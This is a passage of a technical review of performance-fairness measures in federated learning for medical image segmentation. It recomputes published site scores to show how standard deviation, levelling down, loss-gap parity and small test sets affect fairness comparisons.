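Multiplying a standard deviation calculated with n in the denominator by √(n ÷ (n − 1)) converts it to one calculated with n − 1, where n is the number of sites. The factor is 1.41 for two sites, 1.155 for four and 1.095 for six.

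Dividing by n seems the more natural choice, because performance fairness is about the hospitals that took part, and all of them are in the calculation. Dividing by n − 1 is the usual way to estimate the variation in a large population from a random sample. It would suit a claim about hospitals in general, but six public collections are not a random sample of hospitals. Definitions written for other kinds of data differ. Wang and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of participants, while *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) specifies the "sample variance", which normally means dividing by n − 1.

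Dividing by n instead of n − 1 does not affect the ranking within one table, because every spread changes by the same factor, but it can affect the ranking when figures come from different papers. On the prostate task, Siomos and colleagues' own method, FedCLAM, has a spread of 1.96, against 1.80 for FedAvg. Dividing by n turns the 1.96 into 1.79, so someone who compared that figure with the unconverted 1.80 would find almost no difference between the methods.

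### Sites, training runs and patients

The number after a ± sign in these papers is usually not the spread across sites. Zhu and colleagues report a FedAvg score of 76.35 ± 2.39 for the hospital RUNMC, where 2.39 is the standard deviation of that hospital's score over three training runs. It shows how much the score depends on chance events in training, such as the order of the images. The standard deviation of FedAvg's scores across the six hospitals is 4.80 (dividing by n).

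A single table cell can report both variation across sites and variation across repeated runs. Li and colleagues give the variance for one task as 724 ± 72, where 724 is the variance across devices and 72 is how much that figure varied over five random splits of the data. A method can have little of one kind of variation and a lot of the other. Naseer and colleagues found that the worst-site score varied almost twice as much between random seeds with FedBN as with FedAvg, which a single run could not have shown.

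When there are several runs, the result also depends on whether the scores or the spreads are averaged. Suppose two hospitals score 80 and 90 in one run and 90 and 80 in the next. Each run has a standard deviation of 5 (dividing by n), but both hospitals average 85, so the standard deviation of their averages is zero. Averaging the scores first never gives a larger spread than averaging the spreads, and it gives a smaller one whenever the pattern across sites changes between runs. A hospital would install one trained model, not an average over several runs, so the spread within each run is closer to what the hospitals would experience.

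The spread across sites also leaves out variation among patients within each hospital. Jiang, Siomos, Yan and their colleagues each publish one score per site, so their tables don't show this variation.

### A lower spread with five of six hospitals worse off

Levelling down means making results more even by worsening the better-off without helping the worst-off. The usual definition of performance fairness permits it.

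Yan and colleagues' prostate results are close to an example. CGSV, one of the methods they compared, estimates each site's contribution from how closely its updates match the combined update. Its designers aimed for collaboration fairness, but Yan and colleagues also measured the spread of its scores across sites. The "squared distance" columns give (aₖ − ā)², with a mean of 88.78 for FedAvg and 87.42 for CGSV.

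| Site | FedAvg | Squared distance | CGSV | Squared distance | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.84 | 8.67 | 82.36 | 25.64 | −3.48 |
| 2 | 92.27 | 12.15 | 91.02 | 12.94 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 93.58 | 22.99 | 90.14 | 7.38 | −3.44 |
| 4 | 87.89 | 0.80 | 87.25 | 0.03 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 92.47 | 13.58 | 91.06 | 13.23 | −1.41 |
| 6 | 80.66 | 66.02 | 82.71 | 22.22 | +2.05 |

The squared distances from the mean add up to 124.2 for FedAvg and 81.4 for CGSV. Dividing by six and taking the square root gives standard deviations of 4.55 (4.54 in the paper) and 3.68. CGSV is therefore fairer by the usual definition, even though its mean is 1.36 points lower and five of the six hospitals would get worse outlines from it than from FedAvg.

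The standard deviation fell partly because site 6, the weakest under FedAvg, gained 2.05 points, and partly through levelling down, as the other five sites lost points. The gain at site 6 alone would have reduced the standard deviation to 3.97 and raised the mean. The losses at the other five sites alone would have reduced the standard deviation to 4.17. A model with only those losses would be worse than FedAvg at five hospitals and better at none, but it would still count as fairer by standard deviation.

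The worst-site score also obscures a loss at a weak site here. It rises from 80.66 to 82.36, but the 82.36 belongs to site 1, which was the second-weakest site under FedAvg and lost more than any other site.

Yan and colleagues noticed the problem, writing that CGSV and a similar method, CFFL, achieve their fairness "by sacrificing global performance". The effect may also be specific to their set-up. When Jiang and colleagues ran CGSV on prostate data from the six hospitals, the spread was 2.91, compared with 2.90 for FedAvg.

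Zhu and colleagues' prostate results contain a similar case. Ditto, a personalised method that gives each site its own model but keeps it close to the shared one, has a standard deviation across sites of 2.93 (3.21 if divided by n − 1), compared with 4.80 for FedAvg. RUNMC, the weakest hospital under FedAvg, gains 2.07 points, but the other five, including the second-weakest, HK, lose between 0.65 and 4.11. Ditto therefore helped only one of the two weakest hospitals on this task, although Zhu and colleagues list it among the methods that "protect underperforming clients".

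There are harsher examples outside medicine. Li and colleagues' method gives more weight to devices with high loss, and a parameter q sets how much more. On artificial data, raising q from 2 to 5 lowered the variance from 410 to 369. It also lowered average accuracy from 74.7% to 67.2% across all devices, from 32.2% to 30.0% for the worst tenth, and from 99.9% to 94.3% for the best tenth. The drop in overall average accuracy is far larger than the variation between runs, but the changes in the variance and the worst tenth are not.

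Wang and colleagues tested the same method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, divided among simulated participants. The standard deviation fell from 17.24 under FedAvg to 14.54, but overall accuracy also fell, from 30.94% to 24.97%. The greater evenness didn't help the worst 5% of participants, whose accuracy fell from 0.20% to zero. AFL, a method that trains for the worst participant, lowered overall accuracy further, to 20.84%, but raised the accuracy of the worst 5% to 4.03%.

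In both cases, the relative measures worsened while the variance improved. In Li and colleagues' example, the angle to the all-ones vector grew from 15.6 to 16.3 degrees. In Wang and colleagues', the ratio of standard deviation to accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.58. But the relative measures do not reveal the drop in CGSV's mean. The mean fell by only 1.5% while the standard deviation fell by 19%, so s ÷ ā improved as well. Medical segmentation scores are mostly high, so the relative measures can differ only slightly from the standard deviation.

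### A higher spread with five of six hospitals better off

FedCLAM adapts the server's update to each site's training progress. In Siomos and colleagues' prostate results, its mean score is 93.74, compared with 92.77 for FedAvg.

| Site | FedAvg | Squared distance | FedCLAM | Squared distance | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.46 | 1.71 | 92.85 | 0.79 | +1.39 |
| 2 | 93.06 | 0.09 | 94.61 | 0.76 | +1.55 |
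| 3 | 92.61 | 0.03 | 94.77 | 1.07 | +2.16 |
| 4 | 95.40 | 6.93 | 95.71 | 3.89 | +0.31 |
| 5 | 93.84 | 1.15 | 94.27 | 0.28 | +0.43 |
| 6 | 90.24 | 6.39 | 90.21 | 12.44 | −0.03 |

The squared distances from the mean add up to 16.29 for FedAvg and 19.23 for FedCLAM. Siomos and colleagues divide by n − 1 = 5, which gives standard deviations of 1.80 and 1.96. By this measure FedCLAM is less fair than FedAvg, even though five hospitals improved and the sixth lost only 0.03 points, too little for a doctor to notice.

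Site 6 accounts for the whole increase in spread. Its score hardly changed, but the mean rose by almost a point, which nearly doubled the site's squared distance from the mean. The spread among the other five sites fell from 1.47 to 1.04.

Siomos and colleagues describe FedCLAM's fairness on this task as "very competitive". Their stated measure of fairness is the standard deviation, and FedCLAM ranks eighth of the nine methods in their table on that measure, though first by mean score. The description is defensible if fairness also includes not harming any site.

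The higher spread is still arguably a concern, because site 6 was already the weakest hospital and gained nothing from a method that helped all the others. If the hospitals share the cost of the project, site 6 has some reason to complain about how the gains were distributed. But going back to FedAvg would not meaningfully help site 6.

### Guarding against levelling down

The simplest remedy is to publish the mean and the worst-site score next to the spread.

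| | Mean | Worst-site score | Best–worst gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg to CGSV | −1.36 | +1.70 | −4.22 | −0.86 |
| FedAvg to FedCLAM | +0.97 | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.16 |

Taken together, the figures show that FedCLAM raises the average and leaves the lowest site score practically unchanged. CGSV appears to lower the average and raise the minimum. That description is roughly accurate, but the table does not show that five hospitals did worse or that a different site now has the lowest score.

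Kharaghani and colleagues build the condition into the definition. Let F(x) be the average loss of model x across the sites. A model qualifies only if F(x) is within a tolerance ε of the lowest average loss that any model achieves:

|F(x) − min F| ≤ ε

Among the models that qualify, the one whose performance varies least across sites, measured by variance, is the fairest. The qualifying requirement is meant to stop a model from being judged fairest because it performs equally badly everywhere. Li and colleagues had already used a similar rule, choosing the value of q that lowered the variance most while keeping average accuracy within 1% of its original value. They applied the rule to validation data, and the accuracy limit did not always hold on the test data. On the artificial task, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.0%.

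A tolerance rule excludes the worst cases, but its result depends on the tolerance, ε. Suppose the rule uses mean Dice instead of loss and the only candidates are FedAvg and CGSV on Yan and colleagues' prostate data. CGSV is excluded at a tolerance of one point but qualifies and is selected at two. The result also depends on which methods are candidates. If Yan and colleagues' own method is included, with its mean Dice of 93.25, neither FedAvg nor CGSV qualifies at either tolerance.

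The rule can still prefer a model that is worse for most hospitals. In Siomos and colleagues' prostate table, a tolerance of one point from the best mean makes FedFA the fairest method, with a spread of 1.65. FedFA scores lower than FedCLAM at five of the six hospitals and 0.53 points higher at the sixth. A one-point tolerance on the mean of six hospitals allows the best hospital to lose six points if the others stay the same, and that loss may well make the model look fairer by reducing the spread.

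A stricter check, which needs no tolerance, is whether any site does worse. A model is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves one site without harming another, and Wang and colleagues discuss this as a further standard of fairness. Pure levelling down always fails the check, because it lowers scores at some sites and raises none. FedCLAM fails against FedAvg only because it scores 0.03 points lower at site 6. The check cannot rank FedAvg and CGSV, since each is better at some site. Choosing between them means judging whether 2.05 points at site 6 are worth the losses at the other five. That requires all six scores, and with so few sites there is little excuse for not publishing them.

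## Comparing each site's result with what it could achieve alone

A full list of site scores does not show whether a low-scoring hospital could have done better. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, RUNMC, one of six hospitals in the prostate data, scored equally badly with local training and with FedAvg. Lowering the other five hospitals' scores to match would not help RUNMC's patients. Some researchers therefore judge fairness by how far each site's score is from its own baseline, such as its score with local training.

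### Why equal losses can be the wrong target

Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, argue that equal losses can make a model needlessly bad at sites with easy data. As before, Fₖ(w) is the loss of model w on site k's data. Let Fₖ* be the lowest loss that any model of the same type can reach on those data. If a shared model gives every site the same loss c, then

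c = Fₖ(w) ≥ Fₖ* for every site k

and therefore c ≥ maxₖ Fₖ*

So every site's loss must be at least as high as the best achievable loss at the hardest site.

Suppose the loss is 1 minus the Dice score. Hospital A has clear images and a best achievable loss of 0.05. Hospital B has blurred images and a best achievable loss of 0.20. A reasonable shared model might have losses of 0.07 at A and 0.23 at B, which are Dice scores of 0.93 and 0.77. B's Dice score can't exceed 0.80, so making the two equal would require A's to drop by at least 13 points. B would gain at most 3 points, and only if the shared model were the best possible one for B.

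The bound holds only for exact equality, which Li and colleagues had already rejected as a goal. A method that favours equality without requiring it is not subject to the bound, but it still prioritises the hospital with the blurred images, even when that hospital's results can hardly improve.

### Equal loss gaps and EAGLE

Erraji and colleagues propose equalising the loss gap instead, which is the difference between a site's loss and its best achievable loss:

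rₖ = Fₖ(w) − Fₖ*

In the example, the gaps are 0.02 at A and 0.03 at B, so the model is nearly fair by this definition. If all sites have the same best achievable loss, equal gaps and equal losses are the same thing.

Their algorithm, EAGLE, minimises the average loss plus λ times the average squared difference between the gaps of two sites, taken over all pairs. The setting λ controls how much evenness counts. For n sites, the gradient of this objective is the ordinary one with each site's part multiplied by

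mₖ = 1 + (4λ ÷ (n − 1)) × Σⱼ (rₖ − rⱼ)

A site with a larger gap than the others gets a multiplier above 1, and a site with a smaller gap gets one below 1. Training then goes as follows:

1. Each site first trains the best model it can on part of its own data. The loss of that model on held-out data serves as the estimate of Fₖ*.
2. In each round, every site measures the gap of the shared model it has received. It then trains as in FedAvg, but multiplies each step by mₖ.
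3. The server averages the models with equal weights and uses the reported gaps to calculate the multipliers for the next round.

With λ = 1, hospital A's multiplier is 1 + 4 × (0.02 − 0.03) = 0.96 and hospital B's is 1.04. If the formula used plain losses instead of gaps, the multipliers would be 0.36 and 1.64, so B would have more than four times A's influence.

The multiplier can also become negative. With two sites, this happens when λ times the difference between their gaps exceeds 0.25. The better-off site then trains the model to do worse on its own data. Erraji and colleagues rescale the multipliers in every round to keep training stable, but a negative multiplier stays negative.

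EAGLE was tested on artificial two-dimensional points and images of handwritten characters, not on segmentation. One test divided the EMNIST characters very unevenly among ten participants. Another, DirtyMNIST, gave five participants different shares of ambiguous digits. A negative gap means the shared model did better than the participant's own model.

| Data | Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
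|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | FedAvg | 0.106 | −0.459 | 0.033 | 69.2% |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.073 | −0.381 | 0.020 | 68.7% |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 5 | 0.203 | −0.245 | 0.020 | 65.0% |
| DirtyMNIST | FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8% |

On EMNIST, λ = 1 made the gaps more even and reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest gap improved by much less than it varied between runs (0.17 for FedAvg and 0.12 for EAGLE).

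The last row shows that equal gaps do not prevent levelling down. All five DirtyMNIST participants did better than they had alone under FedAvg and worse with λ = 3, even though the variance of their gaps with λ = 3 was about a sixteenth of FedAvg's. Erraji and colleagues warn about this and leave the choice of λ to the user.

### FOCUS and desert fairness

*FOCUS* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) made a similar proposal earlier. It gives the example of some hospitals with sharp images and careful labels and others with coarse images and noisy labels, and argues against lowering the first group's performance for the sake of the second. It measures fairness by the largest difference between any two sites' loss gaps. Its method groups similar sites, trains one model per group, and has each site combine the models' predictions, weighted by how well each model fits the site's data.

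They tested it on artificial data, restaurant and film reviews, and rotated images. In one test, three of ten participants had their photographs turned upside down. Their method reduced the largest difference between gaps from 1.115 under FedAvg to 0.360, and raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.8%. In the same test, Li and colleagues' method at its strongest setting reached 0.379, which is almost as fair by this measure, but its model was right on only 12.1% of the images.

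The two proposals estimate the baseline differently. Chu and colleagues trained a model on the pooled data of all participants in the same group, so a small site's baseline benefits from the other participants' data. They could pool the data because they had created the groups themselves. Hospitals that cannot pool their scans cannot calculate this baseline directly, but any hospital can train a model alone.

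Desert fairness, in the sense of what a site deserves, ties performance to the quality of a site's data. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, measure quality by the uncertainty that more training cannot remove, which they estimate from how unsure a locally trained model is about its predictions. A model is fairer in this sense if sites with less uncertain data get higher accuracy. (Erraji and colleagues describe the idea as performance in proportion to each site's best local loss, which is not quite the definition Carey and Wu give.)

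Carey and Wu do not claim that desert is always the right principle. They describe three hospitals in one network that train a brain tumour classifier together, and vary the reason why hospital A is behind:

| Hospital A's situation | Principle that fits |
|---|---|
| It is rural and has too few images to train a good model | Give priority to the worst-off site |
| It lacks the money for a good scanner | Make performance equal |
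| It has the money but chose to spend less on image quality | Reward the sites with better data |

In a fourth case, each region has its own tumour types and the hospitals maximise overall accuracy. The patients at hospital A did not choose its scanner in either the second or the third case. These two cases could also produce identical images and scores, so we cannot use any statistic calculated from them to decide which principle applies.

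### A poor baseline makes a poor result look fair

The main difficulty with requiring equal loss gaps is how it treats hospitals with few scans, such as rural ones. Such a hospital usually trains a poor model alone, so even a mediocre shared model is a large improvement. Erraji and colleagues point out that a site needs enough examples to estimate its best loss reliably. But even with a reliable estimate, a baseline set by what the hospital can do with its own scans would hold the model to a lower standard for its patients because the hospital lacks data.

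One example is HK, the smallest of the six prostate hospitals in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. The values in the last column come from applying EAGLE's formula to the published test scores, with 1 minus Dice as the loss and λ = 1.

| Site | Local training | FedAvg | Gain | EAGLE multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | 86.41 | 86.29 | −0.12 | 1.23 |
| RUNMC | 76.37 | 76.35 | −0.02 | 1.23 |
| BIDMC | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 | 1.12 |
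| UCL | 84.06 | 87.15 | +3.09 | 1.08 |
| I2CVB | 80.30 | 87.06 | +6.76 | 0.90 |
| HK | 62.32 | 78.48 | +16.16 | 0.45 |

HK has the second-lowest score under FedAvg, but its baseline is so low that EAGLE would cut its influence by more than half. BMC would get the highest multiplier, although it scores almost eight points higher than HK. This weighting may be a reasonable way to share the project's benefits, but it is hard to defend as a way to decide which sites' outlines most need to improve.

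The pancreas results in the same benchmark are even clearer. Ditto, one of the personalised methods, produced scores close to local training at every site:

| Site | Scans | Local training | Ditto | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 162 | 22.58 | 17.84 | 54.71 |
| Mayo Clinic Florida | 151 | 68.14 | 67.50 | 72.11 |
| Northwestern University | 30 | 16.23 | 14.60 | 33.97 |
| Allegheny Health Network | 17 | 58.57 | 57.18 | 71.35 |
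| Mayo Clinic Arizona | 25 | 72.00 | 72.50 | 72.81 |

The standard deviation of the differences from local training (dividing by n) is 1.7 for Ditto and 11.1 for FedAvg. Ditto is therefore far fairer if fairness means equal gaps, even though FedAvg gives better outlines at all five hospitals. The ordinary spread is 24.77 for Ditto and 15.10 for FedAvg, so FedAvg is fairer by that measure.

A site's local score is not always a good guide to what its data make possible. Zhu and colleagues attribute the very low local scores in New York and at Northwestern to limited data, but New York has the most scans of the five sites. Its local score also varied by almost 12 points between runs. Training may have failed there, in which case the local score reflects the training settings as much as the images.

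### Local training as a minimum

A local baseline is more useful as a minimum than as a target. Economists call the condition that nobody should do worse than they would alone individual rationality. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) applied it throughout training on images of digits and small photographs, counting costs and payments as well as accuracy. Under an earlier incentive scheme, between 79% and 100% of participants were still worse off in total after 200 rounds than they would have been alone. Hospitals that only use the finished model have less reason to care about losses during training, but they still have good reason to apply the condition to the final result.

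On the retinal images that Jiang and colleagues used, all six sites scored lower with FedAvg's shared model than with a model trained only on their own data. Five of them lost between 0.2 and 5.4 points. Site 5 scored 79.77 alone and 40.81 under FedAvg, so its images cannot be the main reason for the low score. Jiang and colleagues' own method, FedCE, gives more weight to sites whose data differ from the rest. It raised site 5's score to 57.30, the best of any federated method, recovering 16 of the 39 points lost. It also reduced the standard deviation across sites (dividing by n − 1) from 18.66 to 12.70, the lowest of any federated method in the comparison. Local training had a standard deviation of 3.95 and a higher mean score than every federated method.

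Zhu and colleagues' polyp data contain a similar case at site 5, the ETIS-Larib dataset. The last column gives the highest score any of the 13 federated methods reached at each site.

| Site | Images | Local training | FedAvg | Ditto | Best federated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC-300 | 60 | 72.84 | 89.99 | 77.32 | 91.00 |
| CVC-ClinicDB | 612 | 88.33 | 85.14 | 84.78 | 87.72 |
| CVC-ColonDB | 380 | 80.03 | 78.06 | 75.12 | 79.48 |
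| EndoTect | 200 | 65.41 | 68.94 | 71.85 | 80.06 |
| ETIS-Larib | 196 | 71.59 | 49.68 | 68.07 | 68.07 |
| Mean | | 75.64 | 74.36 | 75.42 | |
| Spread, dividing by n | | 7.86 | 14.23 | 5.62 | |

Zhu and colleagues leave local training out of their fairness tables. The spread of its scores across sites, recomputed here from the site scores, is little more than half of FedAvg's. Ditto's spread is lower still, making it the fairest of the three on this measure. However, Ditto and FedAvg both score below local training at the same three sites. Part of Ditto's evenness comes from CVC-300, the smallest site, which gained 17 points over local training with FedAvg but only 4 with Ditto.

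No federated method matched local training at those three sites. At two of them, the best method came within 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs. At ETIS-Larib, Ditto fell short by 3.5 points, which is within its variation of 5.1, but FedAvg fell short by 22 points, which is far too much to be chance.

A site can pass this test without getting the best possible model. Shiranthika and Saeedi's pooled model scored 0.79 on ETIS-Larib, which suggests the other sites' images can help there if the training combines them well. The test can also be too strict. As Erraji and colleagues note, a hospital may join partly to get a model that handles rare cases. A test set drawn from its usual patients contains few of those cases, so it may understate what the hospital gains from joining.

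### Correlation with local scores, and distance from them

Jiang and colleagues also use local scores to measure fairness, but neither of their two measures checks whether a site did worse than alone. Let xₖ be site k's score after local training and aₖ its score under the federated method. The first measure is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, multiplied by 100, and higher counts as fairer. The second is the Euclidean distance, where lower counts as fairer:

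distance = √(Σ(aₖ − xₖ)²)

The correlation measure comes from work on collaboration fairness. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) used accuracy after local training as a proxy for contribution and measured fairness as the correlation between that accuracy and final accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report the same kind of correlation as evidence of performance fairness, which is a different concept. The correlation is high when the hospitals that do well alone also do well together, so it measures whether existing differences persist. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023) separates the two ideas, measuring "fairness" with a correlation and "equality" with the standard deviation.

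The correlation can be high even when the shared model seriously harms the weakest site. For example, if three hospitals score 80, 85 and 90 alone and 40, 65 and 90 with the shared model, the correlation is a perfect 100 because the scores keep the same order and relative spacing. Yet the weakest hospital has lost half its score, and the spread is five times as large. If the shared model instead scored 85 at all three hospitals, the scores would be perfectly even and the correlation would be undefined.

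Distance reflects the loss at the weakest hospital, but it counts an improvement over local training the same as a decline. In Jiang and colleagues' prostate results, FedCE beat local training at four of the six hospitals, and those four gains make up 83% of its squared distance. Local training itself would score perfectly on both measures.

The published values also differ from those obtained by applying the formulas to the site scores in the same paper:

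| Task and method | Correlation, published | Correlation, recomputed | Distance, published | Distance, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, FedAvg | 88.82 | 90.6 | 38.94 | 39.5 |
| Retina, FedCE | 88.94 | 88.4 | 24.57 | 22.6 |
| Prostate, FedAvg | 88.67 | 83.1 | 3.31 | 3.6 |
| Prostate, FedCE | 98.25 | 86.0 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

On the retinal task, site 5 scored more than 16 points higher with FedCE than with FedAvg, but the published correlation hardly changes and the recomputed correlation falls. The published and recomputed distances both show the improvement clearly. On the prostate task, FedCE's published distance of 1.09 is impossible with the published scores, because one hospital's score alone differs from its local result by 1.76. Jiang and colleagues may have used scores from other runs. Recomputing the correlation from the published scores reduces FedCE's advantage over FedAvg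 on this task from about 10 points to 3.

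## How far reported differences in spread can be trusted

A site's published Dice score is an estimate that depends on which patients happened to be in the test set and on randomness in training, so repeating the experiment would give a different score. With only four to six sites, an error in one site's score can noticeably change the spread, and some published differences between methods are no larger than that change.

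### Few sites

A standard deviation calculated from six values is imprecise. If the sites were a random sample of hospitals whose scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation among all such hospitals would run from 0.62 to 2.45 times the calculated value (using the n − 1 formula). With four sites, it would run from 0.57 to 3.73 times. On four retinal sources, Siomos and colleagues report a spread of 7.79 for FedAvg and 2.83 for their own method, FedCLAM. On the same assumptions, the intervals are 4.4 to 29.0 for FedAvg and 1.6 to 10.6 for FedCLAM.

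These intervals are only a rough guide because public collections are not a random sample. The overlap between the intervals also doesn't show that the two methods have the same spread across these four sources, because both methods were tested on the same four.

The spread depends heavily on which sites are included. In the prostate data of Zhu and colleagues, FedAvg has a spread of 4.80 across six hospitals (dividing by n). Leaving out RUNMC would reduce it to 3.67, and leaving out HK as well would reduce it to 0.99.

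The retinal results of Jiang and colleagues depend even more on one site. They note in their appendix that one source has a different image setting, "dual" where the others are "mono", and that this may not apply to most medical applications. That source is almost certainly site 5, which scored 40.81 under FedAvg. The spread on this collection therefore mostly measures how well a method handles one unusual kind of image.

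### Two or three test patients

The two smallest prostate sites in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, BIDMC and HK, have 12 patients each. A fifth of them are held back for testing, so each site's score comes from only two or three patients. HK has about 13 slices per patient, so its test set has roughly 26 to 39 images. But slices from one patient resemble each other, and a model that fails on one will often fail on the next, so these images provide much less information than the same number from different patients.

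Suppose HK has two test patients. If one of them scored ten points lower, HK's score would fall by five points and the spread across all six hospitals would rise from 4.80 to 5.99. If that patient instead scored ten points higher, the spread would fall to 4.15. Nine of the 13 methods in the benchmark have prostate spreads between 4.15 and 5.99.

Errors of this kind do not cancel out in the spread. On average they increase it, because random errors push the site scores apart more often than they pull them together. If the errors at different sites are independent and v is their average variance, then (dividing by n)

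expected observed variance = true variance + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × v

A model that works equally well at all six hospitals has a true spread of zero, but the observed spread would be about 3.1 points if the scores of individual patients at each hospital had a standard deviation of 6 points. (The 6 is an assumption, since the papers do not publish scores for individual patients.) The variance of a site's average is 36 ÷ m, where m is the number of test patients. For 6, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 test patients, that gives 6, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 18, or 11.5 on average. The expected observed variance across sites is therefore 5/6 × 11.5 = 9.6, and the square root of 9.6 is about 3.1.

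Comparisons between methods in the same paper are more reliable than the spreads themselves. If one of HK's two test patients has a blurred scan, every method will probably lose points on it, and much of the resulting error cancels when their spreads are compared. Some error remains, because one method may happen to suit those two patients better than another.

### Variation between training runs

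Training the same method again gives a different model, even when the test patients are fixed. Over three runs, Zhu and colleagues report a score at RUNMC of 76.35 ± 2.39 for FedAvg and 74.94 ± 8.94 for FedNova, which corrects for sites taking different numbers of training steps. The FedNova figures could come from runs scoring 66.0, 74.9 and 83.9, for example. RUNMC is one of the two hospitals with the most patients, so this variation is not limited to small sites.

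At RUNMC, the averages for FedNova and FedAvg differ by 1.41 points, but the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its random error) is about 5.3 points, so the data don't show which method is better there. Reducing the standard error of FedNova's average to one point would take about 80 runs, compared with six for FedAvg. These figures are rough, because a standard deviation from three runs could easily be half or several times the true value.

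The ± figures also allow an estimate of how much the spread itself varies with training. If aₖ is site k's average score, ā the mean over the n sites, s the spread and vₖ the variance of aₖ (the square of the published ± figure, divided by the three runs), then approximately

standard error of s ≈ √(Σ(aₖ − ā)² × vₖ) ÷ (n × s)

The table applies this formula to four prostate comparisons. The calculations use n as the divisor for every spread and assume that chance variation is independent between sites and methods.

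| Source | Method | Spread | Change from FedAvg | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | FedCE | 2.02 | −0.62 | 0.13 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Ditto | 2.93 | −1.87 | 0.73 |
| Zhu and colleagues | FedNova | 5.47 | +0.66 | 1.58 |
| Zhu and colleagues | FedBN | 6.31 | +1.51 | 1.20 |

FedCE's improvement is small but nearly five times its standard error, so variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Ditto's is about two and a half times its standard error, which is only suggestive because there were just three runs. The differences that make FedNova and FedBN look less fair than FedAvg in the published table could easily be due to chance. None of these standard errors fully accounts for variation from the choice of test patients, and if all three runs used the same test patients, they don't account for it at all.

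A p-value in a fairness table may not test whether methods differ. Jiang and colleagues report p-values for the correlation between each method's site scores and the local-training scores, and note that theirs are lower than the other methods'. Each of those p-values tests only whether that method's correlation is zero, and FedAvg's correlation is also significant on the prostate data (p = 0.019). Naseer and colleagues compared methods directly over five matched seeds, and only FedProx differed significantly from FedAvg at the worst site. FedProx scored lower (p = 0.019), but this result narrowly misses the stricter threshold of 0.017 usual for three comparisons.

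### Picking the worst site after seeing the results

The lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low, because a site is more likely to come last when it has had bad luck. Suppose all sites have a true score of 85 and the random error at each has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the results would look like this:

| | Four sites | Six sites |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-site score | 81.9 | 81.2 |
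| Best–worst gap | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Spread, dividing by n | 2.4 | 2.6 |

If researchers pick the worst of the six sites under FedAvg and then report how much a new method improves it, the same bias favours the new method. With independent errors, that site would gain 3.8 points on average even if the new method were no better. Testing both methods on the same patients reduces the effect, but variation between runs would still cause some of it.

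Averaging each site's scores across runs before comparing sites can hide part of the spread and make the worst-site score look too high. Zhu and colleagues list 74.94, the average at RUNMC, as FedNova's worst-site score on the prostate data. Suppose the three runs at RUNMC were 66.0, 74.9 and 83.9, and HK scored its average of 78.0 every time. The worst scores in the three runs would then be 66.0, 74.9 and 78.0, which average 73.0.

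Even large gains at the worst site can be uncertain. For the pancreas, the worst-site score in the benchmark is 33.97 ± 6.16 for FedAvg and 41.83 ± 15.96 for FedNova over three runs, both at Northwestern University. The gain of almost eight points therefore has a standard error of about ten. By contrast, FedCE's gain of 16.5 points at Jiang and colleagues' site 5 has a standard error of about four.

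### Four FedAvg results on six prostate sites

Four papers report FedAvg's spread on prostate MRI from six sites. If the published spread depended mainly on the data and the method, the four values should be close.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Siomos and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published spread | 2.90 | 4.54 | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Spread, dividing by n | 2.64 | 4.55 | 1.65 | 4.80 |
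| Mean Dice | 87.82 | 88.78 | 92.77 | 84.05 |
| Worst-site score | 83.87 | 80.66 | 90.24 | 76.35 |
| Training, validation and test shares | 50:25:25 | 60:20:20 | Not stated | 70:10:20, by patient |
| Image size | Resized to 256 × 256 | 384 × 384 | 384 × 384, with adjacent slices stacked | Cropped to 256 × 256 |
| Rounds | 200 | 200 | 500 | 100 |
| Site weights in FedAvg | By number of images | Equal | Probably equal | By number of images |
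| Repeated runs | 3 | None reported | None reported | 3 |

Even with the same formula for all four, the largest spread is almost three times the smallest. The definition of FedAvg also differs between papers. Yan and colleagues give every site the same weight, and Siomos and colleagues probably do too, since their method averages site updates equally and is supposed to reduce to FedAvg without its additions.

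The images may differ as well. The download page for the six-site collection, *A Multi-site Dataset for Prostate MRI Segmentation*, lists three public sources: NCI-ISBI 2013, I2CVB and PROMISE12. Jiang and colleagues cite the same three, along with an earlier paper by the collection's creators, so their six institutions are probably the same. But their training half alone has 2,342 images, while Zhu and colleagues have 1,856 in total. The largest site has 35% of Jiang and colleagues' training images, compared with 25% of all images in Zhu and colleagues' paper. These differences may be because Jiang and colleagues kept slices that show no prostate.

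Only Zhu and colleagues state that they split the data by patient. If the others split by slice, neighbouring slices from one patient could end up in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier. The scores of models trained at a single site are consistent with this. They averaged 87.79 for Jiang and colleagues and 88.16 for Yan and colleagues, but 79.37 for Zhu and colleagues. The lowest single-site score was above 84 in the first two papers and 62.32 in the third. These scores do not prove that the others split by slice, because differences in image preparation and training could also account for some of the gap.

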